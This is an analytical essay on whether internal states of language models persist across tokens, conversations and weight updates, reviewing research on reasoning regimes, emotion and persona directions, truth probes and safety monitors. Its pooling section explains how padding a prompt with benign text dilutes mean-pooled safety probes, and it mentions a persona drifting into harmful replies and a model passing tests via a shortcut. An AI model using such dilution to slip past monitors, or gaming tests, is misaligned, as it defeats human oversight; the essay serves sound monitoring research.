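In *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States*, Harrasse, Lan and colleagues (2026) used switching models to compare four base language models with versions tuned for reasoning. The language models answered questions from four benchmarks, three of mathematics and one of broader knowledge. The researchers split each answer into sentences and recorded the activation at each sentence's last token, from one layer at a time. They then reduced the activations to a few dimensions with CEBRA, an encoder they trained to place neighbouring sentences close together.

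They chose the number of regimes by the Bayesian information criterion,

BIC(K) = −2ℓ + n ln N,

where ℓ is the log-likelihood of the fitted model, n is its number of adjustable parameters and N is the number of observations. The lowest value wins, so an extra regime has to improve the fit enough to pay for its parameters. For example, with three dimensions and 10,000 sentences, a sixth regime would add 28 parameters and would have to raise the log-likelihood by about 129.

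The table gives three of their measures, averaged over the benchmarks. The effective number of regimes, N, weights each regime by how often the model uses it. It equals K if all K regimes are equally common and is lower otherwise. Persistence is the share of sentences followed by another in the same regime. Transition structure is the distance between a row of T and the uniform distribution, ½ Σ_j |T_ij − 1/K|, averaged over the rows. The last column is persistence minus 1/N.

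| Model | Effective regimes | Persistence | Transition structure | Persistence − 1/regimes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B, base | 4.60 | 0.70 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Llama-8B, tuned | 4.65 | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Qwen-1.5B, base | 2.60 | 0.78 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Qwen-1.5B, tuned | 5.30 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| Qwen-14B, base | 3.00 | 0.78 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| Qwen-14B, tuned | 5.80 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
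| Qwen2.5-32B, base | 5.25 | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| QwQ-32B, tuned | 5.59 | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.61 |

Harrasse and colleagues regard transition structure as their most consistent evidence because it rises in every pair, but the last column matches it to within 0.02 in every row of the table. We would expect this if models rarely favoured one switch over another. When every switch to a different regime has a probability of at most 1/K, the distance of a transition matrix row from uniform is exactly the probability of staying minus 1/K. The measure therefore adds little to the other two, and it rises whenever a model has more regimes, even if they last no longer.

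The number of regimes isn't stable either. For the tuned Qwen-14B, the effective number was 5.80, with a standard deviation of 1.86 across benchmarks and runs. It was 7.40 on one set of word problems (SVAMP) but 3.00 on harder mathematics (MATH-500), the same as for the base model. The switching model also tended to use more regimes and leave them sooner when the embedding used principal components instead of CEBRA.

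### Do the regimes persist?

Persistence doesn't rise in every pair, despite the paper's title. After tuning, it rises from 0.70 to 0.82 in Llama-8B but falls from 0.78 to 0.77 in Qwen-14B. These figures come from the final layers, which an appendix says the analysis excludes because activations there mostly reflect the coming output. Averaging the final layers with a middle layer gives a similar result for Qwen-14B, 0.80 before tuning and 0.79 after.

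However, when Harrasse and colleagues fixed the number of regimes at five, persistence rose in all 12 combinations of model and benchmark they tested. They also compared the two versions of Qwen-14B on only the problems both had solved, to rule out an effect of the tuned model's greater accuracy. On those problems, persistence rose from 0.71 to 0.90, and the average stay in a regime rose from 2.9 to 8.7 sentences.

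A theorem in the same paper may explain the conflict. If a switching model has more regimes than it needs, it can split one regime into copies with the same rule and switch between them without fitting the data worse. Suppose a regime accounts for half of the sentences and has a 0.9 probability of continuing into the next sentence. If the model splits it into two copies and picks one at random each time, overall persistence falls by 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5, or 0.225, even though the network has not changed.

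This makes both comparisons hard to interpret. When BIC sets the number of regimes, the tuned Qwen-14B gets more than the base model, which could lower its persistence. When both models get five, that may be more than the base model needs. On SVAMP, the base model's persistence fell from 0.81 with an effective number of 2.4 regimes to 0.54 with five, while the tuned model's rose from 0.75 to 0.84. The data are therefore compatible with longer-lasting regimes after tuning, but an auditor would need to see the comparison at every number of regimes.

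The other controls rule out some simpler explanations. Shuffling the sentences of each answer shortened stays in a state and made the switching model predict worse than a single linear rule. Persistence was still higher in the tuned models in all 12 combinations after retraining CEBRA on pairs of non-neighbouring sentences, so the encoder's preference for continuity did not create the difference. Harrasse and colleagues also removed a term that they say encourages persistence, with little effect. But the term as written adds the same amount to every transition, so it wouldn't favour staying in a state.

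Shuffling the sentences shows that their order matters, but it would also disrupt activations that drifted smoothly without any regimes. A switching model can approximate a smooth curve with several straight pieces, so needing several regimes is weak evidence that separate ones exist. With the true order, adding regimes raised the prediction's R² by 0.04 to 0.12 in the comparisons for which the paper lists figures. In all six pairs, regimes helped the base model more than the tuned one. This may only be because a single rule left less to improve in the tuned models, but if tuning had created the regimes, we would expect them to help the tuned models more.

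The regimes seem related to what the model is writing. In the tuned Qwen-1.5B, one regime contained 78% of the sentences that another model had labelled as managing uncertainty and 68% of those labelled as checking earlier work. This overlap could reflect a lasting internal mode or, as in the tracker, the kind of text the model is processing at that moment.

### Swapping labels and transplanting dynamics

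Harrasse and colleagues describe two of their tests as causal interventions. In one, the state-swap test, they fitted the switching model, shuffled which rule went with which regime, and measured how much worse it predicted the recorded activations. The predictions became much worse for every model and benchmark. But this test changes only the fitted model, not the network, so it shows that the fitted rules differ without showing that the network uses the regimes. For example, we could approximate the curve y = x² with a falling line on the left and a rising line on the right. Swapping the lines would ruin the fit, although the curve has no regimes.

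The transplantation test does change the network's activations. Every 20 tokens, the software reads the base model's activation, finds the tuned model's nearest regime, and looks up the most probable next regime. It then pushes the activation in the direction given by that next regime's rule. Harrasse and colleagues tried this on problems that the base model had failed in all eight attempts. Given eight new attempts with the pushes, Qwen-1.5B solved 60% of its failed grade-school maths problems (GSM8K) at least once, and Llama-8B solved 46%. In the four other settings, the share was between 22 and 33%.

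The score without pushes is zero only because the test set includes only problems that the base model failed eight times in a row. If the model has a 10% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, it has a 43% chance of failing all eight, which would put the problem in the test set. In eight more attempts without pushes, it would have a 57% chance of solving that problem at least once. The paper reports no new attempts without pushes, so the gain could be much smaller than it looks.

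It is also unclear what the pushes transfer from the tuned model to the base model. With persistence around 0.8, the most probable next regime is usually the current one, so the software would mostly push the model to stay in its current regime rather than follow the tuned model's sequence of stages. The push has a fixed length for all but very small activations, however slight the difference between the predictions. A push of that length in a random direction might change some answers too, and the paper reports no test of this. An auditor could settle the question by giving the base model three new sets of eight attempts at the same problems: one without pushes, one with random pushes of the same length, and one with the switching model's pushes.

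## The same state later in a conversation

A switching model may give ten sentences in a row the same label, but the label doesn't show how the network reached that state each time. The network may have maintained the state, with each step depending on the one before. The state may have ended and come back. Or the network may have recomputed it at every token from the text so far.

On the string aba, the parity tracker is even, odd, odd and then even. The odd state lasts for two letters, while the even state ends and recurs. A second tracker illustrates the third possibility. It stores the whole string and recounts the a's after every letter. Its first number always equals the original tracker's, so we can't tell the two apart by recording that number, but we can by changing it. If we change the first number from −1 to +1 after the letters ab, the next a takes the original tracker back to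 −1, and it outputs "odd". The second tracker recounts the a's and correctly outputs "even".

### What can last in a transformer

A standard transformer is more like the second tracker. When layer 21 processes a token, its attention can use what layer 20 produced at earlier tokens, but layer 20 can use only what lower layers produced. The activation after layer 20 at one token can therefore affect the activation after layer 20 at the next token only through the sampled token. If an auditor finds the same state at that site for a hundred tokens, the network has computed it anew at each one, and only the text and the key-value cache have persisted between tokens.

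The rebuilding may still draw on earlier results. After a sad message, a model could attend to the message again at every later token, or it could use what its lower layers have already computed at the tokens in between. An auditor could test this by stopping later tokens from attending to the message. If the state survives, the tokens in between must be supplying it. But they could be doing so just through their words, since a sympathetic reply is a sign that somebody is sad. The auditor should therefore have the model read the same neutral text after a sad message and after a cheerful one, and block attention to the message in both cases.

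It is also hard to establish that a state has ended. Reading one site at every token can show that the state was absent there for a while, but the cache may still hold everything the network needs to restore it.

### Emotions and personas

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, looked for lasting emotional states in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write stories about characters who feel each of 171 emotions, averaged the activations for each emotion, and subtracted the average over all emotions. The result is one direction per emotion, which they call an emotion vector. (They make no claim that the model feels anything.)

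Most of Sofroniew and colleagues' results suggest that the model rebuilds an emotional state when it becomes relevant. In one test, a user says that things in a marriage have been either "really hard" or "really good" lately, then describes an anniversary party in the same words in both versions. In the late layers, activation of the "happy" vector differed only slightly between the versions during most of that description, but the difference became large at the colon after "Assistant", just before the model's reply. Another test described two people with different emotions and then mentioned them again. Each person's emotion became active when the text returned to that person, while the other's stayed low. Sofroniew and colleagues infer that an apparently steady emotion may be the repeated activation of similar concepts, perhaps retrieved from earlier text by attention.

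They also trained a probe to detect a speaker's emotion at every token, whether or not the speaker was showing it. Its accuracy across 15 emotions was 39 to 83%, depending on the scenario, compared with 7% for guessing. But when they ran it on ordinary documents, the highest-scoring passages had little emotional content, so the probe had probably learned quirks of its training dialogues. A lasting state could still exist in a nonlinear form, or implicitly in the keys and values.

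*Decoding Emotion in the Deep* (2025) found a signal that persists. Two small models replied to emotional messages, and a probe predicted the user's emotion from the activation at a single token, up to 400 tokens into the reply. The signal faded with distance, and anger and fear remained readable the longest. However, the paper notes that a well-trained assistant keeps up a calming or sympathetic tone for some time after such messages, so the probe may have been detecting the tone of the reply. The test with identical neutral text would rule out that explanation.

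A persona, the character that a model plays, seems a better candidate for a lasting state. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) averaged the activations of three open models while each answered in its default persona, then subtracted the average for a large set of other characters. A model's position along the resulting direction measures how close it is to its default persona. In a conversation with a simulated user in distress, Llama 3.3 70B moved steadily away from the default until its replies became harmful.

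Lu and colleagues found that a model's position depended mainly on the user's latest message, not on the model's previous position. A user who keeps sending the same kind of message could therefore hold a model in one place without the model carrying anything forward. This makes steady movement weaker evidence of a state that builds on itself. An auditor could test for such a state by asking a routine coding question in the middle of the drift. An immediate return to the default would suggest that the network rebuilds its persona for each message. The auditor should also look at individual tokens, because averaging over each turn, as Lu and colleagues did, hides any gaps within a reply.

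Two copies of a model can also drift when they talk to each other. Li and colleagues (2024) found significant drift within eight rounds, according to *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026). The 2026 paper also discusses the idea that, without a human partner, the model's character converges on whatever training reinforced most. But if each copy's messages keep the other in character, the pair could stay in the same state even though neither network would return to it after being disturbed.

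### Truth directions that flip

An auditor who follows a state through a conversation usually assumes that a direction keeps its meaning throughout. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, mainly on the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, an open model from Google. They gave the model each yes/no question twice, once with the answer "Yes" already supplied and once with "No", and recorded the activation at the answer token. This gave them an activation for both the true and the false answer to every question.

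They then trained a logistic regression on general questions, such as whether sound can travel through the vacuum of space, to separate true answers from false ones. Its weights give what they call a factuality direction. To summarise how well the direction separates the answers to a set of questions, they compute

margin = Σ_i [φ(q_i, a_i⁺) − φ(q_i, a_i⁻)],

where φ is the regression's score before its conversion to a probability, q_i is a question, a_i⁺ is its true answer and a_i⁻ is its false one. For example, a question whose true answer scores 2 and whose false answer scores −3 adds 5 to the margin. If the scores later become −1 and 2, the same question adds −3. A negative margin means that the direction tends to rank false answers above true ones.

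The margin stays the same when both scores rise or fall by the same amount. Lampinen and colleagues saw such a shift in one conversation, where the scores of all answers moved somewhat towards "false". A probe with a fixed threshold would make more errors after a shift like this, even if the margin stayed the same.

Their first experiment used a short prompt in which the user says it is "opposite day" and asks for the opposite of every real answer. Two examples with reversed answers follow. By the end of this prompt, the margin on general questions had turned negative, and a similar direction for ethics had also flipped. Lampinen and colleagues suspected that the first factuality direction tracked the answer the model was supposed to give, which is normally the true one. They therefore trained a new regression that included opposite-day questions, still labelled by the facts, so that the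 new direction had to separate true answers from false ones whether or not the model was supposed to reverse them.

The researchers tested the new direction on two longer conversations. One was a published exchange about whether the model is conscious. In the other, the model describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. Gemma had written neither conversation, so the researchers replayed the text to it. In both, the margin on general questions stayed roughly the same. But on questions about the conversation's topic, such as "Do you experience qualia?" (subjective experiences), the margin became negative, and Gemma's own answers changed too.

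| Questions | Accuracy with no conversation | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | not given |
| Chakras | 77.8% | not given | 0% |

Lampinen and colleagues count a denial of qualia as the factual answer, which some people would dispute. They chose the more dramatic conversations partly because the right answers in them should be less ambiguous.

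Several variations help explain the inversion. When Gemma wrote its own side of the consciousness conversation, the result was similar. When two copies of a model argued over whether they were conscious, with one claiming to be and the other denying it, the margin shifted back and forth as the side changed. After the chakras conversation, a single exchange in which the model criticised its earlier replies moved the margin much of the way back, but not above zero.

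Stories moved the margin much less than the conversations did. It hardly moved after Gemma had apparently written a story about a civilisation inside the sun at the user's request, and it moved somewhat more after a story about a language model that becomes conscious. The changes were also somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma and small in the 4-billion one.

The last experiment used steering, which means adding a multiple of a direction to the model's activations. Lampinen and colleagues fitted another direction at the token before the answer, where steering could still influence the answer. With no earlier conversation, steering along this direction made "yes" more likely. After the chakras conversation, the same steering made "no" more likely on questions about chakras. On questions about consciousness, it had a similar effect with and without the conversation.

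### A different state or a different meaning?

The inversion may mean that the network has entered a different state, in which it represents different claims as true. It may instead mean that the direction has changed meaning, so that a position that used to stand for "true" now stands for something else.

The parity tracker can illustrate both. Suppose its input can also include the letter c, which reverses the sign of its first number. In one version, the readout stays the same, so a c changes the answer from "even" to "odd". In another, a c also reverses the readout, so the answer stays "even". A parity probe trained on strings without c would indicate a change of state in both versions. This would be correct for the first version, but in the second, −1 now means "even" after the c. Setting the first number to +1 after the c distinguishes the two versions, because the first then outputs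 "even" and the second outputs "odd".

Gemma's answers on the topic changed along with the margin, as in the first version of the tracker. The stable results on general questions also suggest a different state rather than a change in the direction's meaning, since a complete change in meaning should have affected them too. The steering result on chakras suggests that the meaning did change, because the same push had the opposite effect. But that experiment used another direction at another token, and Lampinen and colleagues acknowledge that it does not test what the original direction causes. On the consciousness questions, the margin inverted while steering kept its usual effect, which also weakens the case for a change of meaning.

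A third reading fits most of these results better. The direction may always have tracked what the character in the conversation holds to be true. With no conversation, that character is a well-informed assistant, so its views match the facts. On opposite day, it keeps those views and only reverses its answers. When the character is a spiritual teacher, its views depart from the facts about chakras but not about sound. Lampinen and colleagues also favour role-play as the explanation, over a change in what the model knows or believes. On this reading, the direction kept its meaning and the state did change, but "factuality" was the wrong name for what the auditor was tracking. Truth probes tested on a flat-earther role raised the same problem.

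Two tests could help the auditor decide. First, the auditor could train one probe on general and topical questions asked both before and after several conversations, with labels that always follow the facts. The general questions are needed because a probe trained only on the inverted questions could succeed by reversing its sign. If the new probe works in conversations left out of its training, the network still represents the facts separately from the character's views. Second, the auditor could run a causal test by changing only the component along the original direction at the answer token, then asking the model whether that answer was correct. If the same change has the same effect before and after the conversation, the direction has kept its meaning.

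Until someone runs such tests, an auditor shouldn't rely on general questions to check a probe during a conversation. In these experiments, the probe would have passed that check even though its readings on the topic under discussion were wrong. A few questions about that topic with known answers would have revealed the problem. The evidence comes from a small number of conversations, so it does not show how often such inversions happen in ordinary use.

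### Features without memory

Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, question a related assumption in sparse autoencoders. In Bayesian terms, the sparsity penalty in an SAE's loss expresses an expectation about the features before the SAE sees any activation, called a prior. Because the total penalty is a sum over tokens, the prior is a product:

P(z_1, …, z_T) ∝ Π_t exp(−λR(z_t)),

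where z_t is the list of feature strengths at token t and λR(z_t) is the weighted penalty. A product means independence. Under this prior, a feature for French is no more likely at one token if it was active at the previous token, although French text usually continues in French. The prior also implies that an activation needs about as many features at the start of a document as at the end.

Real activations don't behave like this. Lubana and colleagues took the activation at one token and calculated how much of it they could reconstruct as a weighted sum of earlier activations. A context of 500 tokens explained up to 80% of the variance, though even 500 unrelated vectors in a 2,000-dimensional space would explain about a quarter by chance. The estimated number of dimensions that the activations occupy also grew with position in the text.

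With an independent prior, a feature can still stay active for many tokens if the activations require it. The more serious problem is that the SAE can use only K features at a time. Suppose the activations around some point can vary in m independent directions. Lubana and colleagues prove that if K is no larger than m and the SAE reconstructs activations accurately, some neighbouring activations must have different sets of active features.

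The circle of weekdays, for example, has one dimension, so m is 1. Suppose an SAE has 360 features, one pointing at each degree of the circle, and can use only one at a time. It can reconstruct every point with an error below 1%. But it would use the feature at 10 degrees for an activation at 10.4 and the feature at 11 degrees for an activation at 10.6, so the two activations would have no features in common. A state that moved slowly around the circle would look like a long series of brief, unrelated states. If later activations vary in more directions, the same SAE could also show more changes late in a conversation, even if the network was no less stable.

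Lubana and colleagues propose a method called Temporal Feature Analysis, which splits each activation x_t into two parts:

x_t = D z_p,t + D z_n,t.

D is a dictionary of directions, as in an SAE. The first part is what can be predicted from the context. The method computes it by comparing the current activation with earlier ones and taking a weighted average of their codes, much as attention does. The second part is the remainder, which an SAE encodes with a few features. Only the second part has to be sparse, so the first can use any number of features.

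On Gemma 2 2B, the method reconstructed activations about as well as ordinary SAEs. Lubana and colleagues then separated slow from fast changes in the activations and scored how closely the codes matched each. A score of 1 means that the codes and the changes have the same pattern of similarities between tokens.

| Code | Similarity to slow changes | Similarity to fast changes |
|---|---|---|
| Predictable part | 0.75 | 0.18 |
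| New part | 0.19 | 0.75 |
| Ordinary SAEs | 0.35–0.37 | 0.54 |

In 50 artificial stories with clear breaks between events, the predictable parts of two tokens' codes were much more similar if the tokens belonged to the same event. The new parts, and the codes from ordinary SAEs, had little similarity across tokens even within an event. An auditor who wants to know when a long-lasting state changed should therefore look at the predictable part first.

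However, part of this smoothness comes from the method. Two neighbouring tokens average nearly the same earlier codes, so their predictable parts will usually be similar whatever the network is doing. The alignment between the changes and the breaks between events is better evidence, because averaging alone would not produce it. The method still can't distinguish a state the network carries forward from one it rebuilds, because both make an activation resemble earlier ones. A slow change also may not affect the output. For example, when the parity tracker reads random letters, its past predicts the length of the string perfectly but doesn't help predict the next parity, so the slow part would contain length and the new part would contain parity.

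### Counting episodes

Even with a direction that keeps its meaning, the number of times a state occurred depends on how the auditor handles short gaps. An episode is an unbroken stretch of tokens that the auditor counts as one occurrence. Suppose a probe gives these scores to ten successive tokens:

0.2, 0.9, 0.8, 0.4, 0.9, 0.9, 0.3, 0.2, 0.8, 0.1.

| Rule | Tokens in the state | Episodes |
|---|---|---|
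| The score is at least 0.5 | 2–3, 5–6 and 9 | 3 |
| The state begins at 0.7 and ends below 0.35 | 2–6 and 9 | 2 |
| The mean of the last three scores is at least 0.5 | 3–7 | 1 |

The second rule uses different thresholds for entering and leaving, so the dip to 0.4 at token 4 does not end the episode. The third rule smooths over the same dip, but it misses the high score at token 9, where the three-token mean is only 0.43. It also starts and ends the episode late, leaving out token 2 (score 0.9) and including token 7 (score 0.3).

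Whether to count the state as continuing through the dip depends on the claim. If the auditor is reporting what one site contained, the state was absent at token 4. If the claim is about the model's tendency to behave in some way throughout a reply, a dip matters less, because the state may be irrelevant at a comma and the network may rebuild it when it is relevant again. Sofroniew and colleagues describe a coding task in which the "desperate" vector rose as the model's solutions kept failing and fell when a shortcut passed the tests. It partly returned while the model checked the shortcut, then fell again. Auditors could reasonably count this as one episode or two.

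Auditors should choose the rule using other conversations before they count, so that they can't pick the rule that gives the number they prefer. They should also compare the count with the average count when the same scores are shuffled. Five of the ten scores above are at least 0.5, so shuffling them gives 5 × 6/10 = 3 episodes on average, which equals the count under the first rule. These scores are therefore no evidence that the state persists from one token to the next.

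### How monitors pool scores

Monitors that watch a model in use often combine the scores of all tokens into a single number instead of counting episodes. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) lists several ways to do this, which researchers call pooling. On the ten scores above, the last token gives 0.1, the mean gives 0.55 and the maximum gives 0.9. The highest mean of three neighbouring scores gives 0.73. Other monitors use an exponential moving average,

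m_t = 0.5 s_t + 0.5 m_{t−1}, with m_0 = 0,

where s_t is the score at token t. Its highest value here is 0.81. With a threshold of 0.6, the last token and the mean would raise no alarm, but the other three rules would. An attention probe learns how much weight to give each token instead of using a fixed rule.

Adding low-scoring text can greatly reduce the mean score. If 90 more tokens followed, each with a score of 0.1, the mean would fall from 0.55 to 0.145 while the maximum stayed at 0.9. However, using the maximum makes false alarms more likely in longer texts. If one harmless token in 100,000 scored above the threshold, independently of the others, a prompt of 900,000 tokens would almost certainly set off the alarm.

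*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) measured both errors on prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Its probes are meant to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and the findings informed the probes that Google DeepMind deployed in Gemini. The researchers trained the probes below on short prompts, then tested them on attack requests placed in large amounts of code and on harmless prompts averaging more than 900,000 tokens.

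| Probe | Pooling rule | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | mean | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Linear | highest moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Attention | weighted mean of all tokens | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention | sum of each head's highest score | 0.0% | 44.0% |
| Attention | highest weighted mean of ten tokens | 3.0% | 1.2% |

The last rule did best on the two errors together, and Kramár and colleagues chose it for their further experiments. It looks for a short stretch of suspicious tokens, so the rest of a long prompt can't dilute the signal. The moving average flagged 75% of harmless conversations about computer security, compared with 11% for the chosen rule.

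On short texts, the last token can be the best place to look. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) compared pooling rules on texts of at most 512 tokens. The last token reached an AUC of 0.952, the mean over the response 0.932, the maximum 0.885 and the mean over all tokens 0.853, where guessing scores 0.5. *Compression of Emotion in Language Model Representations* (2026) found a similar advantage after a prompt that asked models to name the emotion in a message. Clusters of activations at the final position scored 0.171 for agreement with human labels, compared with 0.045 for clusters of averaged activations, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

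This fits the evidence that models recompute a state at the positions where it is used. Sofroniew and colleagues found that emotion vectors predicted the emotion in a reply better at the colon before it (r = 0.87) than at the end of the user's message (r = 0.59). But a reading at one position may miss a state that was active earlier.

*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that scoring every token and then averaging also lets the auditor display the individual scores. The auditor needs those scores to claim that a state came back, because a state that appeared once can have the same maximum as one that appeared ten times, and the mean does not depend on where in the conversation the high scores occurred.

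## The same state after the model has been updated

Counting how often a state occurs in a conversation assumes that the model's weights stay fixed. But developers keep changing the weights, and after a change the same activations at the same site may represent something else.

Suppose an update swaps the parity tracker's two numbers, so that length comes first and parity second, and changes the output rule to match. The state after the string aab changes from (+1, 0.3) to (0.3, +1). The tracker's answers all stay the same, but the parity probe with w = (1, 0) now reads the length. Because the length is never negative, the probe labels every string "even" and is right on only 50% of a balanced sample. A new probe trained on the updated tracker would learn w = (0, 1) and make no mistakes.

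### Drift and erasure

The swap is a case of drift, because the distinction between even and odd survives the update but moves to another part of activation space. In erasure, the update removes the distinction, for example by fixing the parity number at +1 for every string.

An auditor can tell the two apart by retraining the probe. Let A_base be the probe's AUC before the update, A_frozen the AUC of the same probe afterwards, and A_new the AUC of a probe trained on the updated model. The share of the loss that retraining recovers is

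(A_new − A_frozen) / (A_base − A_frozen).

It is 1 for the swapped tracker, which is pure drift, and 0 for the tracker whose parity number is stuck at +1.

Whether an update has erased a distinction always depends on the kind of probe used to look for it. Nikolaou and colleagues showed that a transformer's last activation almost always determines the whole text, so a complicated enough probe could recover any property of the text after almost any update. But an update can leave a simple probe unable to read a distinction that it could read before.

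### Can two networks share a state?

Philosophers have already debated this problem. In 1989, Paul Churchland proposed that two activations mean similar things when they lie close together in a network's activation space. Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected in 1992 that this doesn't help us compare two networks, because positions are comparable only within the same space, and two spaces are the same only if their dimensions have the same meanings. To say when two dimensions have the same meaning, we would already need the theory of meaning that Churchland was trying to supply. Networks with different numbers of units also have different numbers of dimensions.

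Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, replied that we can ignore the dimensions and compare the relative positions of activations. We give both networks the same m inputs, measure the distance between every pair of activations within each network, and compute the correlation between the two lists of m(m − 1)/2 distances. This correlation does not change if we shift, rotate or reflect either space, or multiply all its distances by a constant. Swapping the tracker's two numbers is a reflection, so the original and swapped trackers have a correlation of exactly 1.

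Laakso and Cottrell trained small networks to sort light spectra into five colours. Networks with between 3 and 10 hidden units had an average correlation of 0.93 with one another but only 0.23 with the input patterns, so they had not just copied their inputs. Networks that received the spectra in different formats also agreed well in most cases, except when one format merely numbered the samples in order of colour. In the second experiment, networks trained on those numbers had a correlation of only about 0.3 with networks trained on the spectra. Laakso and Cottrell attribute this to shorter training, but the result is hard to reconcile with their conclusion that the measure works regardless of how the inputs are encoded.

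Fodor and Lepore complained that on Churchland's view the content of each thought depends on the content of every other. In their reply, Laakso and Cottrell also concede that a representation's content is fixed by its relations to other representations. Any update that moves some activations therefore changes the content of all representations slightly, so an auditor gets a degree of similarity instead of a yes or no. As with distances between activations, a threshold on similarity would not partition the states.

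### High similarity without the same states

The correlation can also be high when the one distinction an auditor cares about has been lost. Suppose we compare the original tracker with one whose parity number is stuck at +1, using strings of 1 to 100 letters, half of them even at each length. The correlation between the two trackers' distances is about 0.98, although the second tracker does not distinguish even strings from odd ones. It is high because length dominates the distances in this sample, as it dominated the clusters. With strings of at most 10 letters, the correlation falls below 0.2.

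Similar effects occur in real models. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, whose transplants between models mostly failed, also compared two models using centered kernel alignment (CKA), a popular similarity score that runs from 0 to 1. In the middle layers, CKA was about 0.01 between the trained models and 0.8 between untrained copies with random weights. A score based on which inputs are nearest neighbours more plausibly rated the trained models as more similar, at 0.18 to 0.30, than the untrained ones, at about 0.05. The paper attributes the odd CKA result to a few very large numbers in the activations, which would have the same effect as length in the tracker.

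Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues object more generally to representational similarity analysis, which neuroscientists use to compare such patterns of distances. They argue that it can lead researchers to wrong conclusions about mechanism, and that this may explain contradictory findings about how closely artificial networks resemble the primate visual system.

Other comparisons ask what one network could do with another's activations. Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021), in *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, stitched pairs of image networks together. They ran an input through the lower layers of network 1, applied a linear map S (plus a constant), and passed the result to the upper layers of network 2:

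F(x) = T₂(S(R₁(x))),

where R₁ is the lower part of network 1 and T₂ is the upper part of network 2. Although the two networks had started from different random weights, the stitched network was often nearly as accurate as network 2, and the worst case they met still kept 80% of its accuracy. CKA was a poor guide to how well stitching worked. Csiszárik and colleagues also cite a finding by Mirzadeh and colleagues that is directly relevant to updates: as networks learned new tasks, CKA stayed constant while their accuracy on old tasks dropped drastically.

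A stricter comparison of similar networks gave the opposite result. *Towards Understanding Learning Representations* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2018) counted two groups of neurons as a match only if the responses of every neuron in each group were close to a weighted sum of the responses in the other. It found little similarity in almost all the layers tested. The two results are compatible because stitching only has to supply what the upper layers need, whereas the stricter test requires each group to approximate the responses of every neuron in the other.

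### Describing activations by their distance from anchors

Laakso and Cottrell's idea can also give an auditor a probe that works on more than one model. In a relative representation, introduced by Moschella and colleagues in 2023, the auditor chooses k example inputs, called anchors, and describes every activation by its similarity to theirs. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, use angles:

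r(x) = [s(h(x), h(a₁)), …, s(h(x), h(a_k))], with s(u, v) = arccos(u · v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)),

where h(x) is the activation for input x and a₁ to a_k are the anchors. The list always has k entries, however many numbers the model's activations contain.

The strings b and a can serve as anchors for the tracker. The activation for aab is 11 degrees from the one for b and 158 degrees from the one for a, and for aaa the angles are reversed. A probe that outputs "even" when the angle to b is smaller works equally well after the swap if the auditor also runs the anchors through the updated tracker. With the anchors' old activations, aaa would be 79 degrees from b and 112 degrees from a, and the probe would misclassify it as even.

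However, some harmless updates change the angles between activations. If an update multiplied the length number by 100 and left the output rule alone, the answers would stay the same, but the angle between the activations for aab and aaa would drop from 147 degrees to about 4.

Bakker and Louizos moved probes between independently trained language models. Ordinary probes performed at chance when transferred between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, even though both models have activations of the same size. Probes on relative representations usually transferred well. One predicted from the first 128 tokens of a maths solution whether the solution would be correct. On models it had not been trained on, its AUC averaged 0.78, compared with 0.82 for anchored probes trained on those models. But it scored only 0.52 on GPT-OSS-20B, where a newly trained probe reached 0.79, so GPT-OSS evidently carries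 the information but in a different relation to the anchors.

One check by Bakker and Louizos bears on Fodor and Lepore's objection. Laakso and Cottrell assumed that we know which activations in two networks correspond, because the same input produced both. Bakker and Louizos hid this information for the anchors and tried to recover it from the distances alone. They matched 20.7% of the anchors correctly, compared with 0.16% by chance. Relative position can therefore identify some states without labels, but far from all.

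### Frozen probes after an update

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, tested what routine updates do to ordinary frozen probes. He trained linear probes on two small open models, Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, at the last token of the prompt. Each probe monitored one of four properties:

- whether the prompt is harmful;
- whether it contains personal information, such as a name or an address;
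- whether it is really unsafe or only resembles an unsafe request (Duan calls this monitor "refusal-compliance");
- whether the situation it describes has high stakes.

The updates were of two broad kinds. Quantization rounds the weights to save memory. LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning, trains a small addition to the weights:

W′ = W + BA,

where W is an original weight matrix, which stays fixed, and B and A are two thin matrices. The developer can keep the addition separate or merge it into W. QLoRA trains the addition on top of a quantized model. Duan's additions taught the models to follow general instructions, to refuse unsafe requests or to remove personal information from text.

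The design combined two models, four monitors, twelve updates and six layers, with five probes for each combination, for a total of 2,880 cells. Duan completed 2,520 of these because some quantized versions of Gemma were not available. He counted a fall in AUC of at least 0.05 as a big drop, and an AUC below 0.70 after the update as a failure.

| Update | Cells | Median change in AUC | Big drops | Failures |
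|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization (8-bit or 4-bit) | 480 | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
| Quantization of weights only | 240 | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
| Quantization of weights and activations | 120 | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| LoRA, separate | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA, merged | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
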